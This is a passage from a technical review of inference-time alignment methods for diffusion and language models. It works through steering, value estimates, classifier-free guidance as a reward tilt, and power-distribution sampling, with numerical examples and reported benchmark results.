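Later experiments are less favourable still. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports that standard Feynman-Kac steering with four particles often fails to beat best-of-4. In *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, the best of four steered particles averaged an ImageReward of 0.69, against 0.74 for best-of-4. With 16 particles, steering was ahead by 1.20 to 1.13. A likely reason is that one mistaken resampling can replace all four particles with copies of the same image, while a larger population usually keeps some alternatives. The same paper found that four steered particles ended as nearly identical images, which makes the method unsuitable for a service that offers users several images.

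Steering has a clearer advantage when the desired outputs are rare. Singhal and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the reward for a text diffusion model to study dangerous behaviour that ordinary sampling seldom reveals. Toxic text made up 0.3% of the model's ordinary samples and 64.7% of its samples when steered with eight particles, a higher share than best-of-N produced.

### Scoring the predicted clean image

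These experiments on images need a value estimate for a picture that is still mostly noise. The usual shortcut, also used in some fine-tuning methods, is to score the network's blurred prediction of the clean image instead of averaging exp(r/β) over the images that could emerge.

The error from this shortcut can be large. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to end as x = 0 or x = 1, and the reward is r = x. At β = 0.25, the true average of exp(r/β) is (1 + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8. The shortcut uses the predicted clean image, x = 0.5, and gives e², or about 7.4, so it undervalues this particle by a factor of almost four.

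The error can also reverse the ranking of two particles. A second particle that is certain to end with a reward of 0.6 has exp(r/β) = 11.0. It should leave 0.4 times as many copies as the coin flip, but with the shortcut it leaves 1.5 times as many. Lowering β makes the error worse. The shortcut's value for the coin flip is too small by a factor of 1.13 at β = 1 and by a factor of 74 at β = 0.1. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* confirms that, in real image models, the error grows with the strength of the reward.

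Sequential Monte Carlo uses the true reward in its final weights, so error in the value estimate only increases the number of particles required. Methods that add the gradient of the estimate to the score don't correct for this error, and it remains in the finished images.

The remedy in the lookahead paper replaces the prediction with a set of rough drafts. Before generating the real image, the program makes n complete images for the prompt with a fast sampler of a few steps, and scores each one. For any noisy image x_t, the estimate is then

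V̂(x_t) = β · log [ w₁ · exp(r₁/β) + … + w_n · exp(r_n/β) ]

where r_i is the reward of draft i, and w_i is proportional to the probability that adding noise to draft i would produce x_t. The weights w_i sum to one. By Bayes' rule this becomes exact as n grows, provided the drafts come from the reference model. In the coin-flip example, with half the drafts at 0 and half at 1, it gives the correct 27.8. Its gradient has a simple formula that pulls the image toward drafts with high rewards and away from the others, so the program never has to differentiate through a neural network.

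With 50 drafts, the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.426 to 0.478, while the time to generate four images rose from 7.1 to 13.4 seconds. A DPO-tuned version of the model scored 0.446 without drafts and 0.489 with them. On SDXL, the method matched the best score of a recent gradient-based method about 9.5 times as fast. However, the experiments used β = 0.0002, at which a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies a draft's weight by e⁵⁰, so early in denoising the method steers almost entirely toward the best draft. The scores therefore reflect something closer to redrawing the best of 50 drafts at full quality than to sampling from a moderately tilted distribution.

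*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* instead trains a network to score noisy images directly. It joins the early layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, to the later layers of an existing reward model. A linear layer connects the two parts, and a short round of training corrects the remaining mismatch between them. Building such a network takes about 10 GPU-hours for 512 × 512 images. One of these networks agreed with human preferences on 84.5% of test pairs at a noise level of 0.5 and 75.7% at 0.9, compared with 85.5% for the original reward model on clean images.

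The stitched network avoids scoring a blurred prediction, but it learns the average reward instead of the soft value because this made training more stable. In the coin-flip example, it would return 0.5 and lead to the same 7.4 as the shortcut. It is more useful for ordinary images, where a reward model may give a blur a badly wrong score, and it is faster. Because each estimate takes little compute, the program can try several next steps for every particle and keep the one with the highest estimate. With four particles, this raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.62 under standard steering to 0.69. As the paper describes the procedure, the weights do not correct for keeping the best proposal, so the particles would no longer approach π* as their number grows.

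### Errors in the base model

All of these methods take the pretrained model as given. *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* (Wen, Grenioux and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors that remain when the model is imperfect, even with unlimited particles. First, the model's distribution may differ from the one the user wants to tilt. Second, some methods calculate weights from the equations of an ideal diffusion process. A learned score does not satisfy those equations exactly, so the weights are slightly wrong at every step.

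Their correction uses a model that gives an explicit energy, the negative log of an unnormalised density, at every noise level. They derive weights that stay valid when the model is imperfect, and gradually replace the model's energy with a known reference energy as the noise disappears. On mixtures of Gaussians, systems of particles and two small peptides, the method closely matched the target distributions, while standard methods still had substantial errors.

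For molecules, the reference energy comes from physics. Nobody has such a formula for good photographs or essays, so the correction cannot be applied to them. It is also less necessary there, because the shared target is defined as a tilt of the reference model's own outputs, including their flaws. Feynman-Kac steering also avoids the second error if its proposals are the model's actual denoising steps, because its weights then depend only on the reward.

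### How hard exact sampling can be

The guarantee that particles approach π* does not bound how many are needed, and for some rewards no efficient method of any kind is likely to exist. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) prove this for very simple rewards in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*. They assume a diffusion model with exact scores at every noise level and bounded outputs, set β = 1, and ask when an algorithm can sample from the tilted distribution in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size.

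If the reward is linear, r(x) = b · x, it always can. The tilted score has a closed form:

tilted score at x = b/√(1 − σ²) + reference score at x + σ²b/√(1 − σ²)

where σ is the noise level. The program asks the model for its score at a shifted point and adds a constant, so it needs neither particles nor value estimates. The coin-flip reward is linear, and this formula handles it exactly at β = 0.25 with b = 4. Learned reward models are far from linear in the pixels, though.

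Quadratic rewards have the form r(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a matrix. When A is positive semidefinite, the reward is never negative and grows as x moves away from zero in certain directions. The rank of A is the number of such directions. For a small fixed rank, Moitra and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm based on the identity

exp(a²/2) = average of exp(z · a) over a standard Gaussian z

The algorithm rewrites a quadratic tilt as a mixture of linear tilts. It samples z from a suitable distribution and then solves the linear problem for that z. Its running time grows exponentially with the rank of the quadratic tilt, and the paper shows that the problem becomes intractable when the rank is unrestricted.

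With the opposite sign, a single direction is enough to make the problem intractable. The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The reference model assigns +1 or −1 to each of d numbers by fair coin flips, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the signed sum. For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the splits with 3 on one side and 2 and 1 on the other have reward 0, and every other split has a reward of −32 or less. Whenever a balanced split exists, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on balanced splits. A fast sampler could therefore quickly solve the partition problem and every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible.

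The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are enormous, so the reward in the proof has exponentially large coefficients. Moitra and colleagues do not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients, though they think one unlikely. The proof also covers only the worst case, so it does not show that typical images are hard. But rewards of this sign are common in practice, for example when a program reconstructs an image from a blurred measurement and penalises the squared mismatch. Soft values are also hard to compute accurately in the hard cases, because a fast way to do so would give a fast sampler through the exact step rule.

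In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee by assuming that value estimates are already available. They start with rejection sampling applied to each step instead of to whole outputs, which accepts each proposal with probability exp((V̂ − B)/β), where V̂ is the estimated value and B is an upper limit on it. This follows the estimated step rule exactly, but, as with whole outputs, most proposals are rejected if B is far too high. They therefore learn a smaller upper limit that depends on the current partial output and that a proposal's estimated value exceeds with probability at most δ.

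They prove that the resulting distribution is close to the one full rejection would give with the same estimates, with an error that shrinks as δ does. A separate bound limits the distance to π* by multiplying the error in the estimates by exp(2R/β)/2, where R is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −1 and 1 at β = 0.25, the multiplier is about 1,490. To guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1, the combined error in V̂/β over all steps would have to be below 0.00007, far lower than anyone expects from a learned value model.

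In practice the method saves a lot of computation. Madhow and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter text diffusion model for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. With β = 0.1, their method raised the average reward from 0.766 to 0.917 and used 1.59 times the computation of an ordinary sample. Full rejection reached 0.923 with 12.6 times the computation, and best-of-2 reached 0.893 with twice the computation. These runs used δ = 0.5, at which the theoretical bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The computation figures also exclude training the value model.

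### Paying per query or paying once

Search multiplies the compute needed for every answer, while training takes a lot of compute once and then adds none per answer. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four particles took 8.1 seconds, 5.7 seconds more than generating a single image. The training runs in *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* took between 85 and 192 GPU-hours. If those figures applied to the same system, training would use less total GPU time than search after roughly 50,000 to 120,000 images. The models and hardware differed, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. A popular service would generate that many images quickly, but a single researcher might never do so.

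The stitched-value paper also allows a fairer comparison of quality than most, because it applies both search and training to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Search with four particles and a stitched value model gave GenEval scores between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on the reward. Six of the seven training runs scored between 0.65 and 0.71, and the seventh scored 0.53. Neither approach clearly leads in quality, though the training runs combined two rewards and the search used one.

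Learned value estimates make the distinction less clear, since they also require resources up front. These requirements are often small. Hwang and colleagues ran all their Agentic Monte Carlo experiments on two desktop GPUs, while their GRPO runs needed eight data-centre GPUs. They could reduce the requirements further by training the value model on attempts by a small open model instead of the closed agent. On SciWorld, this gave GPT-4.1-mini a score of 0.645, compared with 0.616 for best-of-15 and 0.673 with a value model trained on its own attempts. Learned estimates can also speed up training. Stopping the generation of each image early and scoring it with a stitched value model cut one training method from 192 to 85 GPU-hours with no loss of quality.

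When the reward changes, fine-tuned models and learned value models need retraining. The lookahead method and standard Feynman-Kac steering can use the new reward immediately, which suits a developer who is still deciding what to reward. For a closed model, search may be the only choice. Search can also be combined with fine-tuning. Steering the DPO-tuned SDXL raised its GenEval score from 0.581 to 0.676, which is higher than the score from steering the original model.

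## Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

The image models that Singhal and colleagues steered already used classifier-free guidance (CFG), with a weight of 7.5. Nearly all text-to-image diffusion models use it, because the conditional model alone tends to give incoherent pictures that do not follow the prompt. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) calls the reasons for this failure unclear. CFG evaluates the network twice at each denoising step and needs no particles or reward model. It does not sample from a reward-tilted distribution in which the reward measures how well an image fits the prompt, although this is a common explanation of how it works.

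### From Bayes' rule to a difference of two scores

By Bayes' rule, the density of noisy images x_t that go with a prompt c is

p_t(x_t | c) = p_t(x_t) · p_t(c | x_t) / p(c)

where p_t(c | x_t) is the probability of the prompt given the noisy image. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes p(c), which does not depend on the image:

conditional score = unconditional score + gradient of log p_t(c | x_t)

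Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, applies this formula directly. Developers train a separate classifier on noisy images, and at each step the program adds its gradient to the unconditional score. If the classifier and the scores were perfect, this would sample exactly from the conditional distribution. Users usually multiply the gradient by a weight γ above 1 to strengthen the prompt's influence.

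An ordinary classifier won't do, because it has never seen images that are mostly noise. Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier by turning the formula round: the gradient of log p_t(c | x_t) is the conditional score minus the unconditional score. A single network can learn both scores if developers replace the prompt with a blank in a random share of the training examples. CFG then follows

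unconditional score + γ · (conditional score − unconditional score)
= γ · conditional score + (1 − γ) · unconditional score

If the unconditional score for a pixel is 2 and the conditional score is 3, a guidance weight of 7.5 gives a guided score of 9.5, well above both.

### The supposed target as a reward tilt

On clean images, the CFG score would be the gradient of the logarithm of p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ). Rescaled to sum to one, this is the distribution that CFG supposedly samples from. Bayes' rule turns it into a familiar form:

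p(x|c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) ∝ p(x|c) · p(c|x)^(γ−1)

The right-hand side is the conditional model tilted by the reward log p(c|x), the log-likelihood of the prompt given the image, with β = 1/(γ − 1). A weight of γ = 3 gives β = 0.5, and γ = 7.5 gives β ≈ 0.15. The same distribution is also the unconditional model tilted by the same reward, with β = 1/γ. The reward is never positive because it is the log of a probability, so the normalising constant is finite at every weight above 1.

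The tilt favours images that an ideal classifier would give a high probability of matching the prompt. If the classifier gives one image a 90% chance of matching and another 30%, a weight of 3 multiplies the odds between them by 9. Images with a 100% chance of matching keep the same odds relative to each other, however large the weight.

### Why CFG misses the target

To sample from a tilted distribution, a diffusion model needs the gradient of the soft value at every noise level. With the unconditional model as the reference, the correct addition to its score is the gradient of

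log E[ p(c | x₀)^γ | x_t ]

where the average runs over the clean images x₀ that could emerge from x_t. The quantity p_t(c | x_t) in CFG is itself an average, of p(c | x₀) over the same images. CFG therefore adds the gradient of

γ · log E[ p(c | x₀) | x_t ]

For each noisy image, CFG averages the probability of fitting the prompt over the pictures the image could become, then raises that average to the power γ. The target requires raising each probability to the power γ before averaging. Suppose that a noisy image is equally likely to become a picture that fits the prompt with probability 0.9 or one that fits with probability 0.1. At γ = 3, CFG gives it a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, but the correct weight is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 0.365. A second noisy image, certain to become a picture that fits with probability 0.6, gets a weight of 0.6³ = 0.216 under either calculation. CFG therefore gives more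 weight to the second image, although the first should have more. When γ > 1, CFG always gives too little weight to noisy images whose possible pictures differ in their probability of fitting the prompt.

*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) gives the missing term exactly. The correct score is the CFG score plus the gradient of (γ − 1) · R, where R is a Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. R compares the clean images that could emerge from x_t given the prompt with those that could emerge without it. In the example, (γ − 1) · R is log(0.365/0.125), or 1.07, for the undecided image and zero for the other. The missing term pushes samples toward undecided images, and without this push, samples commit too early. In a one-dimensional test, CFG's samples collapsed onto a single peak and missed other regions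 that hold much of the target's probability. The gradient of R shrinks in proportion to the noise variance as the noise disappears, so most of the error from omitting it arises early in denoising.

### A Gaussian example

Bradley and Nakkiran solved a case in which every distribution has an exact formula. Each "image" is a single number. The unconditional and conditional distributions are bell curves centred on zero, with variances 2 and 1 respectively. The target is then a bell curve with variance 2/(γ + 1), also centred on zero.

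Under CFG, a stochastic sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1). A deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start, gives a variance of 2^(1−γ).

| γ | Target variance | Stochastic CFG | Deterministic CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 0.250 |
| 7.5 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0.011 |

Without guidance, the two samplers produce the same distribution. At γ = 3, both produce distributions narrower than the target, by different amounts. For large guidance weights, the stochastic sampler's distribution has about half the target's variance. One sentence in the paper has "about twice" instead, which contradicts the paper's own formulas. These results assume exact scores, so better training would not remove the mismatch with the target.

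This happens because adding noise and sharpening do not commute. With γ = 3 and noise of variance 1, sharpening first and then adding noise gives a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, the correct variance for the target at that noise level. CFG instead sharpens using the scores of distributions that already contain the noise, with variances 2 and 3, which gives a variance of 1/(3/2 − 2/3) = 1.2. This is too narrow.

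In this example, CFG's only error is that it samples the target for a different γ than the one set. At γ = 3, the deterministic sampler produces the exact target for γ = 7, and the stochastic sampler produces the target for γ of about 4.2. To sample the target for γ = 3, a user could run the deterministic sampler at γ = 2.

Bradley and Nakkiran's second example shows that this remedy does not always work. The data form two well-separated clusters, and the prompt specifies one of them. An ideal classifier is nearly certain about almost every image, so the target nearly matches the conditional distribution. CFG still shifts the cluster, because the two clusters overlap at high noise, where guidance pushes samples away from the other cluster. The deterministic sampler also makes the cluster lopsided, and changing the weight cannot turn it into a bell curve.

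### CFG as alternating denoising and sharpening

Bradley and Nakkiran's main theorem describes what stochastic CFG does instead. In the limit of many small steps, each CFG step equals a predictor followed by a corrector. The predictor is a deterministic denoising step for the plain conditional distribution, with no guidance. The corrector is one step of Langevin dynamics, which moves the sample a little along a score and adds a little noise. Repeated for long enough at a fixed noise level, Langevin dynamics produces samples from the distribution whose score it follows. Here that distribution is

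p_t(x|c)^γ′ · p_t(x)^(1−γ′), with γ′ = 2γ − 1

The proof takes one line. A stochastic sampler moves twice as far along the score at each step as a deterministic one. Writing s_c for the conditional score and s_u for the unconditional score,

2 · [γ · s_c + (1 − γ) · s_u] = s_c + [(2γ − 1) · s_c + (2 − 2γ) · s_u]

The first term on the right belongs to the predictor and the bracket to the corrector.

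At γ = 3, the corrector therefore uses a weight of 5. In the Gaussian example, the corrector's target distribution has variance 1/3 at zero noise, while the plain conditional distribution has variance 1. CFG's variance of 0.388 lies between the two because one corrector step per noise level doesn't finish the sharpening.

The theorem also suggests that running the corrector many times at each noise level, with its weight kept at γ, would bring samples closer to the target. Bradley and Nakkiran tried extra corrector steps on the image generator SDXL, mainly to check their theory. More steps tended to improve image quality, and higher weights tended to improve the match to the prompt. With enough steps, some images were good even at γ = 1. The theorem does not cover deterministic samplers, which are more common in practice.

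### What guidance does to the finished distribution

The distribution of the finished images has to be derived from the sampling steps. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, do this for deterministic CFG in one family of cases. The conditional distribution is a mixture of bell curves of the same shape, with their means at equal distances from a common centre. The unconditional distribution is a single bell curve at that centre. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that making the unconditional distribution the less varied of the two fits real models better, because unconditional models produce much cruder images, even though all images together should be more varied than those for one prompt.

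The guided density is a product of two factors. The first is the original mixture with each mean moved γ times as far from the centre and each covariance multiplied by γ. The second factor is

γ^(n/2) · exp( −(γ − 1)/(2γ) · ‖z‖² )

where n is the number of dimensions and z is the starting noise that leads to the image, measured in units of the mixture's own spread. The first factor magnifies the features that set each group of images apart. The second concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would produce from a start of all zeros.

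This concentration has a limit, so mode collapse is bounded in Pfrommer and colleagues' model. The coefficient (γ − 1)/(2γ) never exceeds one half, and they prove that the second factor never becomes narrower than one of the original bell curves, however large the weight.

A one-dimensional example helps separate CFG's errors from the effects of its target. The conditional peaks are at −3 and 3 and the unconditional peak is at 0, all with variance 1. At γ = 3, the supposed target has peaks at −9 and 9, also with variance 1. Calculations from Pfrommer and colleagues' formula give CFG peaks with means of about −8.0 and 8.0, variances of about 1.8, and longer tails toward the centre. The target therefore accounts for the peaks moving outward from −3 and 3, while CFG's own error is to pull them back inward and widen them. CFG's distribution was too narrow in Bradley and Nakkiran's example, but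 here each peak is too wide. The direction of the error depends on how the conditional and unconditional distributions differ.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested their predictions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX-Klein-9B and models trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Higher guidance weights pushed each cluster of images along the predicted direction and had no net effect along random ones. They also chose prompts whose unguided images split almost evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. As the weight rose, more images matched the type that the sampler produced when started from zero noise, though some variety remained. For some models and prompts, starting from exactly zero noise produced badly distorted images, so the researchers removed only the coarse structure of the noise, which makes the test slightly indirect.

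Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, ask how much CFG loses by missing the target. They define alignment as the average of log p(c|x) minus its average under plain conditional sampling, and measure the loss in perception by the KL divergence from the conditional distribution. This is the RLHF trade-off with the conditional model as the reference, so by the Gibbs variational principle no sampler or fine-tuned model achieves more alignment than the target at the same divergence. Along this frontier, a small further gain in alignment increases the divergence by γ − 1 times that gain, or 2 times at γ = 3 and 6.5 times at γ = 7.5.

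In the first Gaussian example, CFG stays on the frontier but lands farther along it than the user asked. CFG does worse in real image models. For the ImageNet class "zebra", Metzer and colleagues estimated that CFG departed further from the conditional distribution than the target did for the same alignment, at every weight they tried. A variant called adaptive projected guidance improved on CFG in the FLUX.2 models but made little difference in simpler ones. The departure needed also varies widely between prompts. A small departure increases alignment with "goldfish", whereas coral reefs need a large one, which adds more coral to the images.

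They also show that the loss of coverage, measured as the increase in KL divergence from the unconditional distribution, equals the alignment gain plus the perception cost. As the guidance weight rose, FLUX.2 lost variety much faster on some prompts than on others. At a recommended weight of 6.25, its pictures of corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle, while its pictures of houses still varied in building and framing up to a weight of 13.

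The name "perception cost" is misleading. The quantity measures distance from the model's own conditional distribution, so it is zero for unguided images, even though people usually find these worse than moderately guided ones.

### Guidance for masked text

The same error occurs in masked diffusion models, which use no Gaussian noise. They start from a row of blanks and fill them in one by one, in random order. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) analyses a version of CFG that raises the conditional rate of filling each blank to the power γ and multiplies it by the unconditional rate to the power 1 − γ. This samples exactly from the target when there is only one blank, because there are no later choices to average over, but not when there are two.

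Suppose the texts 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, and an ideal classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 of fitting the prompt. The table compares the target at γ = 3 with the output that He et al.'s formula predicts.

| Text | Fit to prompt | Target | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.559 |
| 01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.186 | 0.254 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.186 | 0.187 |

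A text that begins with 0 and whose second token is blank is in the same position as the undecided image earlier. CFG gives it a weight of 0.125 instead of 0.365, so the best text comes up too rarely.

He and colleagues also show that when the output is a single token, guidance changes nothing if the class shares no outputs with any other class. Otherwise, it shifts probability from the shared outputs to those that only this class produces, and in the limit of large weights the probability of the shared outputs falls to zero. A user who asks for a typical member of a class may therefore get only its most distinctive members. Large weights also make a sampler with a fixed number of steps less accurate, because the blanks fill in so abruptly.

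### Methods that aim at the target

Jiao and colleagues propose the most direct correction, soft best-of-N, which generates N unguided images and selects one with probability proportional to p(c|x)^(γ−1). This requires p(c|x) only for finished images, and a diffusion model can estimate it itself. The program adds noise to the finished image, and the network predicts that noise once with the prompt and once without it. A prompt that fits the image makes the prediction more accurate. The reduction in squared error, suitably weighted and summed over all noise levels, gives log p(x|c) − log p(x), which equals log p(c|x) up to a constant that cancels in the selection. Metzer and colleagues cite earlier work that used diffusion models as classifiers. The estimate has to be accurate, because the selection multiplies any error in log p(c|x) by γ − 1 and then exponentiates it. At γ = 7.5, an error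 of 0.5 changes an image's weight by a factor of about 26.

The number of draws is a more serious obstacle. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, the variance v that governs convergence is only 0.155, and 16 draws bring the divergence from the target below 0.01. But for an image made of 100 independent numbers of this kind, v would be about 1.8 million. Real images have far more dimensions, though their pixels are not independent.

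Feynman-Kac correctors, which Skreta and colleagues introduced in 2025, use sequential Monte Carlo instead. CFG uses the scores of a sequence of distributions that ends at the target when the noise reaches zero, but it misses the target because its samples do not match those distributions along the way. The correctors weight each particle to make up for the discrepancy and then resample, so a large enough population does match them. This takes several particles for each usable image.

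Gibbs-like guidance, the method of Moufad and colleagues, needs only one sample at a time. It relies on CFG being almost correct when there is little noise. The method first generates a complete image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adds a moderate amount of noise and removes it with CFG at full weight. The first image settles the overall composition before strong guidance can narrow the range of compositions, and the later rounds sharpen the result.

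The method reaches the target only in the limit of many rounds with very little noise. In the Gaussian example at γ = 3, if each round adds noise with variance 1, the variance of the samples settles at 0.39, about the same as for stochastic CFG. With noise of variance 0.1, it settles at 0.48, close to the target's 0.50, but takes more rounds to get there. Starting from the conditional distribution's variance of 1, two rounds reduce it to 0.44 with the larger noise but only to 0.84 with the smaller.

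### Whether reaching the target improves images

Moufad and colleagues compared their method with CFG and with limited-interval guidance, which applies CFG only at intermediate noise levels and is not designed to sample from the target distribution. They used two image models trained on ImageNet, one small and one very large. FID and FD-DINOv2 measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Precision measures realism and recall measures variety, so higher is better for both.

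| Model | Method | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | CFG | 2.30 | 88.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Small | Limited-interval | 1.71 | 80.75 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Small | Gibbs-like | 1.78 | 75.38 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Large | CFG | 1.81 | 56.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Large | Limited-interval | 1.50 | 40.08 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Large | Gibbs-like | 1.48 | 42.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Gibbs-like guidance beat CFG on all four measures with both models. In a text-to-audio test, it lowered the corresponding distance from 1.78 to 1.61. However, limited-interval guidance did about as well on images, so the gains may come simply from avoiding strong guidance at high noise. Gibbs-like guidance also ran for only two rounds, far from the limit in which it reaches the target. More rounds made the scores worse, but each round then had fewer denoising steps because the total computation was fixed.

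FID results give a deeper reason to doubt that the target explains why guidance helps. FID compares generated images with real ones, so a perfect conditional model would get the best possible score without guidance. But Moufad and colleagues found the lowest FID at guidance weights of 2.3 for the small model and 2 for the large one. Since guidance brought the images closer to real ones, it must be correcting errors in the model.

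Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two reasons why images might improve as γ rises. The ideal guided distribution may look better to people, or the real sampler may come closer to the ideal one. They think both probably happen. They illustrate the second with a small network trained on data with one dominant cluster. The network learned the score more accurately near that cluster than elsewhere, so without guidance its samples away from the cluster were less accurate than those of a sampler with exact scores. At γ = 3 both samplers concentrated around the dominant cluster, where the network was accurate, and the gap between them shrank.

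Guidance with a weaker model supports the same view. Karras and colleagues showed in 2024 that a smaller or undertrained version of the model can replace the unconditional model. When both versions receive the prompt, the difference between their scores points away from mistakes that the weaker model makes more often, rather than measuring how well the image fits the prompt. Extrapolating along this difference reduces those mistakes in the stronger model.

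On this evidence, a sampler that reached the target exactly would mainly make the effect of changing γ more predictable, and would probably produce more variety. It would not necessarily produce better pictures, because the target is built from learned distributions and inherits their errors. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that the benefit of CFG may shrink as unconditional models improve.

### Mixing a base model with a tuned one

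Reinforcement learning guidance applies the CFG formula to a different pair of models. In place of the unconditional and conditional scores, it uses the scores of a base model and of the same model after fine-tuning on a reward:

base score + λ · (tuned score − base score)

A weight of 0 gives the base model and a weight of 1 gives the tuned model. Weights between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of the training, and weights above 1 strengthen it.

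The shared target gives this weight a precise meaning. If training reached the tilted distribution at temperature β, then on clean images

p(x)^(1−λ) · [p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)]^λ = p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)/β)

This is the reference distribution tilted at temperature β/λ. A developer could therefore train once for all strengths of alignment instead of retraining at each β, but both networks have to run at every denoising step.

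As with CFG, and for the same reason, the mixture is exact only at weights of 0 and 1. The earlier coin-flip image has a final reward equally likely to be 0 or 1, so for a model tuned perfectly at β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 1.86. To imitate β = 0.25, the user sets λ = 4, which gives the image a factor of 1.86⁴ = 11.9 instead of the correct 27.8. Setting λ = 0.5 gives 1.36 instead of 1.32. Weakening the alignment of a tuned model is thus safer than strengthening it. Real training also stops short of the tilted distribution, and a weight above 1 extrapolates the errors from training along with the improvements.

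### Best-of-N Guidance

*Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment*, from October 2026, moves the selection step of best-of-N into the denoising process. The program denoises N images side by side. At several intermediate steps it computes the network's prediction of each clean image, scores the predictions with a reward model and picks the best. It then adds to the score of every other image the term

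(best predicted image − own predicted image) / noise variance

This change makes an image's prediction equal to the best one. The best image continues unguided. The method doesn't use the gradient of the reward, and it needs no extra evaluations of the diffusion network because denoising already requires the predictions.

Unlike resampled particles, each image keeps its own noise and changes only its direction, so the finished images can differ in layout and appearance. If the program applied the full correction at every step, they would all become the same picture.

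The paper relates the method to the reward-tilted distribution through Lu's formula for the tilted score. For any noisy image, the exact correction points from the average of the clean images it could become under the reference model to their average under the tilted model. Weighting a set of candidate images gives an estimate of the second average. As β goes to zero, all the weight moves to the candidate with the highest reward, which gives the formula above. Even this limit is approximate, because the candidates are blurred predictions taken from the other particles rather than independent samples. The method pushes images toward high reward but does not sample from the tilted distribution at any chosen temperature.

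Best-of-N Guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with ordinary best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo. It also raises the average quality of all N images, which ordinary best-of-N leaves unchanged, so it suits services that show users several pictures. In that setting, it reached 1.3 times the ImageReward score of the latest competing method based on sampled images and ran 1.6 times as fast. The score ratio means little, however, because the ImageReward scale has no natural zero.

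## Whether sampling from the base model can replace reinforcement learning

Classifier-free guidance computes its reward, log p(c|x), from the image model's own scores. For a language model, the reward can be obtained more directly, as the log of the probability the model gives to a finished text. The resulting tilted distribution needs no human comparisons, answer checker or training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reported that sampling from this distribution came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes beat it on other tasks.

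Their result bears on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds to the base model, the pretrained model that serves as the reference model here. Some researchers think that training on checkable answers mostly "sharpens" the base model, so that it more often produces the solutions that were already most probable. If so, a good enough sampler could get the same results from the base model without this training.

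### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete text to a power α above 1 and rescales:

π_α(x) = π_ref(x)^α / Z_α

At α = 4, the value in most of the experiments, a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the single most probable text. It is a reward tilt with r(x) = log π_ref(x) and β = 1/(α − 1), because

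π_ref(x) · exp( (α − 1) · log π_ref(x) ) = π_ref(x)^α

So α = 2 corresponds to β = 1, and α = 4 to β = 1/3.

Lowering the sampling temperature takes little extra compute, but Karan and Du prove that it gives a different distribution. At temperature 1/α, the program raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales before drawing the token. Suppose the first token is *a* with probability 0.4, after which only one ending is possible, or *b* with probability 0.6, after which three endings are equally likely. The four complete texts then have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

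At α = 2 the power distribution squares these four numbers. The text that begins with a gets 0.16 and the other three get 0.12 between them, so a has a probability of 0.57 after normalization. Per-token sharpening squares 0.4 and 0.6 instead, which lowers the probability of a from 0.4 to 0.31, even though a begins the most probable text. Per-token sharpening omits the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible endings, which is 1 after a and 1/3 after b. This factor accounts for what can follow each token, as the soft value does in any tilt.

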